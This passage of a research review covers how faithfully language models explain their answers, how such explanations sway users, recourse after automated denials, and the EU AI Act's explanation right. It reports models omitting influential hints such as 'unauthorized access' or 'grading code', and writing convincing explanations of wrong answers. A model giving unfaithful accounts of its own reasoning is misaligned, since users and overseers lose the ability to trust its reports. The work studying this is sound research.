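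Another analysis identified the driver from the model's actual choice. Models named an attribute other than the driver in 42% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% of those where they were furthest apart. Many disagreements were therefore about which of two similar influences was slightly larger.

For 314 choices where the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, the researchers hid one or the other and asked the models again. Hiding the driver changed 186 choices (59%), and hiding the named attribute changed 113 (36%). The reasons the models gave often did influence their choices, but were usually not the strongest influences.

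Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a new session, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, almost exactly as often as the reason given with the choice did. The models therefore had no clear advantage in explaining a choice they had just made, as we would expect if they inferred the important attribute from the question.

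### Testing the tests

A low score can mean that an explanation is unfaithful or that the test is poor. To tell the two apart, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava created them by changing the facts stored in a model.

Suppose the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. The researchers make one version of a model accept that she is a researcher and another accept that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should give it a higher score for the first version than it gives an explanation saying that she is a lawyer. With u_i as the faithful explanation in pair i, v_i as the unfaithful one and F as the test's score, the test's diagnosticity over n pairs is:

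D = (1/n) Σ_i 1[F(u_i) > F(v_i)]

Zaman and Srivastava measured seven tests on four tasks with a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The table shows the lowest and highest of the eight results for each test, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Test | How it works | Explanation comes | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Compares input contributions to the answer and the explanation | After the answer | 0.35–0.90 |
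| Simulatability | Checks whether an observer predicts better with the explanation | After the answer | 0.01–0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word and looks for it in the explanation | After the answer | 0.00 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | Before the answer | 0.29–0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with ellipses | Before the answer | 0.27–0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error into the reasoning | Before the answer | 0.41–0.60 |
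| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | Before the answer | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | As above | Before the answer | 0.32–0.94 |

No test reliably beat guessing. Paraphrasing came closest. It tests whether an explanation still leads to the same answer after rewording, as a faithful one should. It scored above 0.50, the score for guessing, in all eight results, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. CC-SHAP did best among the tests for post-hoc explanations, scoring above 0.50 in five of eight results. On the most complex task, which required multi-step reasoning, no test was significantly better than guessing.

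A test that can only pass or fail an explanation often gives both explanations in a pair the same verdict, and the formula counts such a tie as a failure. A score near zero therefore does not mean that the test rated unfaithful explanations higher. When the researchers scored the filler-token test as pass or fail, its result for Qwen on the fact-checking task dropped from 0.82 to 0.01. The inserted-word test is also limited because it only detects whether an explanation omits a random word inserted into the question. Neither explanation about Rihanna would be expected to mention that word, so the test cannot show which occupation the model relied on.

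One weakness of the benchmark is also that Zaman and Srivastava mostly changed a model's knowledge by stating the new facts in its prompt, and the model may not have used them. They checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable text for the altered model. This was nearly always true for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies between cities and countries. CC-SHAP's highest scores, 0.90 and 0.94, are weak evidence that it works because they came from the analogy task.

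Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, propose a test in which no one has to choose a feature in advance. The model reads its own explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. It then answers those inputs, and the researchers compare these answers with the original answer. Suppose the model labels a review negative and explains, "The reviewer calls the plot thin." It then writes several other reviews that fit this explanation. If it labels some of them positive, calling the plot thin was not sufficient for the negative label.

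Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally failed this test and that larger, more capable models did no better. But unlike the other tests, this one requires the stated reason to be sufficient for the label. A thin plot may have strongly influenced the label without being enough to produce it alone, so an explanation can fail because it is incomplete even when everything it reports is accurate.

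### Training models to report influences

If researchers can measure whether an explanation names what changed the answer, they can also train a model to name it. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) removes words from the input to estimate which one influenced the prediction most, then trains the model on explanations built from that word.

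*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs. They added either a single word to a question or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. In one example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report changes the likely motive from being helpful to taking credit.

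The model then explained its answer to the altered question, with that answer already in the context. It received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not changed it, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so always or never mentioning them would earn only half the possible reward.

Before training, what Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B mentioned had almost no correlation with what influenced them. For inserted words, training raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If a model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.54 corresponds to being right about whether an insertion influenced it roughly 77% of the time.

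Cheah and colleagues also trained models simply to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this fairly well, but when they had to explain an answer, they often still failed to mention the influence. Detecting an influence and reporting it thus seem to require separate training. (For inserted opinions, the paper gives identical correlations for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. This would be a striking coincidence, so at least one pair may be an error.)

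The influence labels came from the models before training. A trained model might no longer change its answer in the same cases, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The program that checked for mentions searched only for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that named the word but denied that it mattered could still count as a mention.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's reasoning and what the user sees. They took Qwen3-8B's own responses to questions with supplied information and used the repeated questions to label each influence. In their full method, CREDIT, they replaced only the closing line about what the answer relied on, then trained the model on the corrected responses. For comparison, they trained another copy to acknowledge influential suggestions in its chain of thought. The table shows results for the final answer.

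| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Told to credit only what changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The model trained on its reasoning reached 0.74 there, but none of this improvement carried over to its final answer. A user who saw only the final answer would have learned nothing about the influence. CREDIT also worked on three other models, and all four ended between 0.85 and 0.90.

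A much simpler rule does nearly as well. The rule is to assume that a suggestion was influential whenever the answer matches it. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, mainly because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer on their own. In the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway, the rule scores 0.50, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. This result is better evidence that the model learned something about its own dependence on the suggestion.

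The training generalized only partly. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting the output of a software tool, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four types of information fixed this and helped with some types not used in training, but it hardly helped Qwen3-8B report an answer placed in the developer's instructions.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models observe their own processing. A model could learn to estimate from the question alone whether it would have known the answer, then name the suggestion as the source of its answer if the question looks hard. Among responses whose reasoning included a draft of the final line, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% after training, up from 2% before. The final line may be right in many of those cases, but the model is not simply repeating what is in its reasoning.

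*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves explanations without retraining. It contradicts an explanation, measures how much the model's prediction shifts, then repeatedly revises the explanation and the prompt to increase the shift. This raises the measured faithfulness. But, as with the editing test that Dhaini and colleagues used, any text that can steer the model scores well, even if it doesn't name what produced the original answer.

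### Guiding the explanation with information from inside the model

Alon and colleagues also tried to correct explanations while the model writes them. They first use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backward through a model's calculations, to estimate how much each token in the question contributed to the answer. They then make the model pay more attention to those tokens as it generates the explanation:

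A′_i = A_i + αR_i

A_i is the model's attention to token i, R_i is that token's estimated relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the change. In Llama, the change applies to layers 17 to 19, where the model begins to favor a particular answer. The value of α is 0.06 because larger values made the text repetitive.

They compared this with asking a more direct question. The ordinary prompt asked for the reasons behind the model's choice, and the direct prompt asked for the true reason and told the model to list any external hint separately. The table gives the share of Llama's explanations that reported the hint.

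| Hint | Ordinary question | Ordinary question with guidance | Direct question | Direct question with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Markup | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Stanford professor | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Guidance helped with every hint, but asking directly helped more for three of the four. For Qwen, by contrast, asking directly increased mentions of the professor from 66% to 83% but made little difference to mentions of the other hints or reduced them. Guidance raised Qwen's mentions of unauthorized access from 14% to 30% even with the ordinary question.

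Unlike the training methods, guidance gives the explanation new information about how the model computed this particular answer. However, every example tested involved a hint that had changed the answer, so the results don't show whether guided explanations would also credit hints that had no effect. If relevance propagation assigns a high score to any conspicuous hint, they could, as GPT-5 mini's explanations did for most suggestions, whether or not the suggestion had affected the answer. Alon and colleagues could check this by applying the guidance to questions where the model was given the hint and kept its original answer.

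## Explanations shown to users as justifications

Most people who ask a chatbot why it labeled a film review "negative" use the reply to decide whether the label is right. They rarely test whether the reply names what produced the label. An explanation can help or harm their decision, depending on whether it makes wrong answers easier or harder to notice.

### When a supporting text is evidence

A model that explains the label "negative" with that label already in its context will usually support it whether or not it is right, so the support alone is very little evidence that the label is correct. A reader can easily mistake the explanation for a second source that agrees with the answer. When a second doctor examines a patient and reaches the same diagnosis as the first, her opinion does add evidence, because she might have reached a different one.

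Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn. Let p be the reader's confidence in the answer before reading the explanation, c_R the chance that an explanation of a right answer convinces the reader, and c_W the same chance for a wrong answer. After reading a convincing explanation, the reader's confidence should be:

p′ = p · c_R / [p · c_R + (1 − p) · c_W]

Suppose a model labels 70% of film reviews correctly, and the reader knows this but has not seen the review.

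| Explanations of right answers that convince | Explanations of wrong answers that convince | Confidence after a convincing explanation | Confidence after an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |

If explanations of right and wrong answers are equally convincing, a reader who starts out 70% confident in an answer should stay at 70% however good the explanation sounds. If 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers come with convincing explanations, an unconvincing explanation should lower the reader's confidence more than a convincing one should raise it.

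The calculation applies to a reader who judges an explanation only by how convincing it is. A reader who checks the claims can learn much more. For example, anyone who multiplied the factors that GPT-4 gave for a prime number would see that they were wrong. An explanation written to support a wrong answer can therefore expose the mistake, but only to someone able and willing to check it.

### How convincing explanations of wrong answers are

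In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) chose 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and had models argue for the second-best answer to each. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble", which is marked wrong in the dataset. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, on a scale of 1, 3 and 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. Ajwani and colleagues call this "adversarial helpfulness" because the explanation helps people believe something false.

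All three increases were statistically significant, but two were tiny. The ratings before the explanations should have been about the same for all three models, since the crowdworkers were judging the same answers, but they differed by up to 0.78, more than the largest increase. The researchers also told the models to convince people that the wrong answer was definitely correct and not to admit that other options were possible. GPT-4 Turbo later identified selective use of evidence in 67% to 79% of the explanations, but those instructions must have encouraged it.

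The experiment included no right answers, so it cannot show whether people find explanations of right answers more convincing. To make this comparison, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a Llama model explain right and wrong answers to exam questions, using the same range of styles for both. Each of 205 participants saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, rated their trust in each from 1 to 7, and reported what the rating depended on.

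In about 65% of cases, participants said they relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

The figures of 4.53 and 4.59 probably make the explanations seem more alike than they are in ordinary use. Participants who recognized a wrong answer would often have credited their own knowledge, which removed those cases from the comparison. The researchers also discarded the explanations that a model had rated least trustworthy, and these may have included the ones most likely to reveal that an answer was wrong. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, presumably because more people knew the answer.

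Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied questions that most people can answer without help. They took 100 questions about social situations and general common sense, and chose the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. After reading one or both arguments, people rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no argument.

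| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions: right answers | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions: wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Social questions: difference | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| General questions: right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions: wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
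| General questions: difference | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but, unexpectedly, lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain, since people do not normally defend what nobody doubts. The two shifts cut the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers by more than 40%. Some of the change could be due to different raters, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

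### False trust in answers to exam problems

People need explanations most when they cannot judge the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore looked for participants who could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problem, and recruited high school graduates online. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers were right, as four of them were, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

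The 125 participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, or a post-hoc list of reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post-hoc texts. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong:

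false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
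| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only explanations with reasons for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Participants who saw one-sided reasons accepted more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation (58.0% against 54.2%), but they also accepted more right answers, and that difference was much larger. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although Palod and colleagues state that explanations increased it. Participants made as many correct judgments with the full chain of thought as with reasons for and against. The summary also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, an effect the researchers credit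 to the two-sided format alone.

The experiment is also too small to rank the formats. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, which is larger than any difference in that column (the largest is 11.1 points).

False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. In this experiment, half the answers were wrong. If 95% had been right and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust with one-sided reasons would have been about 4% instead of 43.9%.

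After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of cases for the one-sided reasons and in only 56.5% for the full chain of thought. But DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided reasons from the problem and the answer alone, so they could not be a record of how R1 had worked. Participants seem to have taken a clear argument for the answer as an account of how R1 reached it.

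On problems that participants said they could not solve, those who saw one-sided reasons judged the answer correctly 51.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The rate was 56.7% with reasons both for and against the answer, and 58.9% with the full chain of thought.

### Arguments for more than one answer

One way to make explanations less one-sided is to show arguments for several answers. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who judged whether factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote either a verdict with an explanation or two arguments, one for the claim and one against it. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

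The table gives the share of claims that participants judged correctly, split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right. The claims are split this way even for groups that did not see the verdict.

| What participants saw | Claims GPT-3.5 got right | Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| An argument for each side | 73% | 56% |
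| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Showing people arguments for both sides removed this harm, but it also made them less accurate when GPT-3.5 was right.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of right verdicts, and people's accuracy is A_R when the verdict is right and A_W when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is:

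a · A_R + (1 − a) · A_W

With these figures, one-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments than arguments for both sides once the model is right more than 60% of the time. The acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues give a similar threshold of about 64%. This assumes that people would read explanations from a more accurate model in the same way. Arguments for both sides therefore seem most useful for questions that a model often gets wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-3.5's verdicts would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

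Participants' comments suggest how the two arguments helped. In 41.8% of cases, people compared the strength of the two sides. In 26.9%, they noticed that both arguments supported the same verdict, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other. A more capable model may be able to argue well for the wrong side too, which would remove this clue.

Seeing arguments both for and against a claim can also show users a specific point to check. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers in career wins. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim repeated that he was third, while its argument against gave his actual rank, fifth. Some participants still believed the wrong argument, but they could see which fact was in dispute.

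The ratings that Palta and colleagues collected suggest that two-sided arguments should not be used everywhere. On everyday questions, reading both arguments lowered people's ratings of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points and left them less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than they were with no argument. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o argued against it by saying that people often share bedrooms, which is true but not a good reason for readers to change their minds. Two-sided arguments may therefore mislead people who can already judge an answer, though they may help people who cannot.

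The content of the opposing argument matters too. When DeepSeek-V3 gave reasons to doubt DeepSeek-R1's correct solution to one integral, it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any that R1 had made. A careful reader might take this as a sign that the answer is right, while another might become less confident for no good reason.

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and propose that models present arguments without deciding. In their medical example, the model lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor chooses. They suggest measuring whether this improves decisions, but they have not tested it.

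### Evidence that the reader can check

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants who could check the claims against Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time overall, almost the same as those who read GPT-3.5's explanations. Their accuracy depended less on whether GPT-3.5 was right, but they took about 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims.

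Showing people GPT-3.5's explanation along with the passages did not combine the advantages of both. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the difference is uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that people will use the evidence to correct a bad explanation. Those who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they do seem to have read the passages.

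Evidence in an explanation helps readers only if they examine it. Otherwise, it can make the explanation more persuasive without making the answer easier to check. Some participants wrote that they had believed a wrong explanation because it quoted the passages, and Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics tended to increase trust in wrong answers. However, Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

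Proof-Before-Preference makes a model commit to quotations before its verdict. This might also help readers notice more mistakes, but Tapwal and colleagues did not test that.

### A notice that the explanation came afterward

An easier option is to tell people that the model wrote its explanation after choosing the answer. Sarkar proposed a similar notice saying that the model cannot explain its own behavior. None of the experiments above tested such a notice, so they provide no direct evidence that it works.

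The responses to DeepSeek-V3's explanations suggest that people need this information, since they did not realize that the text was produced separately from the process it seemed to describe. But a warning that makes people trust every answer less would not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To do that, it would have to reduce c_W from the earlier calculation, the chance that an explanation of a wrong answer convinces the reader, by a larger proportion than c_R.

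The wording of the notice could also matter. "The model wrote this explanation after it answered" is accurate, but readers may not see why the order is important. A more informative notice would be, "The model wrote this to support its answer, and it might have written an equally convincing explanation for a different answer." A developer could test both versions by showing people right and wrong answers with and without each notice, and comparing how often they accept the answers.

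### What an applicant needs to know after a denial

People whose applications have failed may need to know what would change the decision, as well as why they should believe it was correct. Arunkumar (2026) studied this problem in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* using decisions made by fixed rules, for which a program can work out exactly which changes would succeed.

In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a denial. An open model, Gemma 4 12B, received the rules, the application and the decision, and explained that the family's assets were too high. This explanation is true and consistent with the decision, and it names a rule that produced the decision. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home.

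Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let x be the application, D the decision rule and Δ the set of cited facts that the person could change while still asking for the same thing. Then:

RV = 1 if D(y) = "allow" for some application y that differs from x only in Δ; otherwise RV = 0

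For the family, RV is 0 if the explanation cites only the assets and 1 if it cites both the assets and the home. When several reasons would each justify a denial, citing one of them is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. Suppose a company's system refuses outsiders who lack a password and also refuses outsiders who connect from abroad. An outsider who lacks a password and connects from abroad could get in by joining the company, because both reasons depend on being an outsider. The two reasons for denying the family housing have no fact in common, so the explanation needs to cite both.

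Arunkumar examined seven rule systems, covering permissions for software and documents as well as US food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough. The percentages give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so they are not the rates among real applicants.

Twenty models then explained denials from these systems. Depending on the model, 23% to 99% of the explanations of the more complicated denials were recourse-valid. The five most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 92% to 99%, but averaged 84% on denials with at least four reasons.

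Arunkumar also had three models each judge 2,800 of the explanations. The judges rated, from 1 to 5, whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing the facts mentioned would reverse the decision. The table shows how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

| Judge | Explanations whose reasons it rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUC of the correctness rating | AUC of the rating for whether acting on it would work |
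|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most explanations cited a rule that justified the denial, so the high correctness ratings may not be mistakes. But the ratings are weak evidence of whether an explanation would help the applicant. Asking directly whether acting on the explanation would work was much more informative, at least with the two better judges.

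The most effective simple remedy was to ask for every rule that had caused the denial. This raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking three smaller models what the person should change made almost no difference. When Arunkumar instead gave these three models a complete list of the reasons that a program had derived from the rules, an average of 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid.

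A recourse-valid explanation may still contain bad advice, since the measure requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. When Arunkumar asked the same three models what the person should change and then applied exactly the changes they proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of denials with several reasons rested on facts that applicants cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. The most useful explanation for these applicants would be that no change they could reasonably make would reverse the decision. Arunkumar did not measure whether models' explanations include this.

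When a language model makes the decision, no list of rules can show which changes would alter the outcome. An organization could still check an explanation by changing the facts it cites and running the application through the model again several times. A user can test a chatbot's refusal in a similar way, by changing the part it objected to and asking again. If the chatbot still refuses, the stated objection was not enough to guide the user, even if it was one of the causes.

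### The legal right to an explanation

Some laws entitle people to an explanation of a decision that affects them. Arunkumar mentions data-protection law, which requires meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a further right to people affected by decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the act lists these systems, which include ones used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 covers every category on the list except critical infrastructure.

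The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where EU law already provides the same right.

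The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for Article 86, but the article's current status is uncertain. Amendments that entered into force on July 27 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the *National Law Review* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 (for Annex III), and August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so postponing them does not by itself postpone the right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the same chapter as the duties. If the postponement extends to those rules, people may be unable to use Article 86 until December 2027.

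The wording does not require an account of the model's internal calculations or expressly require advice on how to get a different result. An organization might argue that "your assets exceed the limit" gives the main element of a decision, even if the applicant would be denied again for a second reason. The plural "elements" suggests that an independent reason should be included, but the article does not define the term.

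A post-hoc explanation from a language model is unlikely to satisfy the other half of the requirement, which is to explain the system's role. For that, the organization has to report what the system recommended, whether a person reviewed the recommendation, and how much it influenced the final decision. The model usually has none of this information in its context when it writes an explanation, so the organization would have to get it from its own records.
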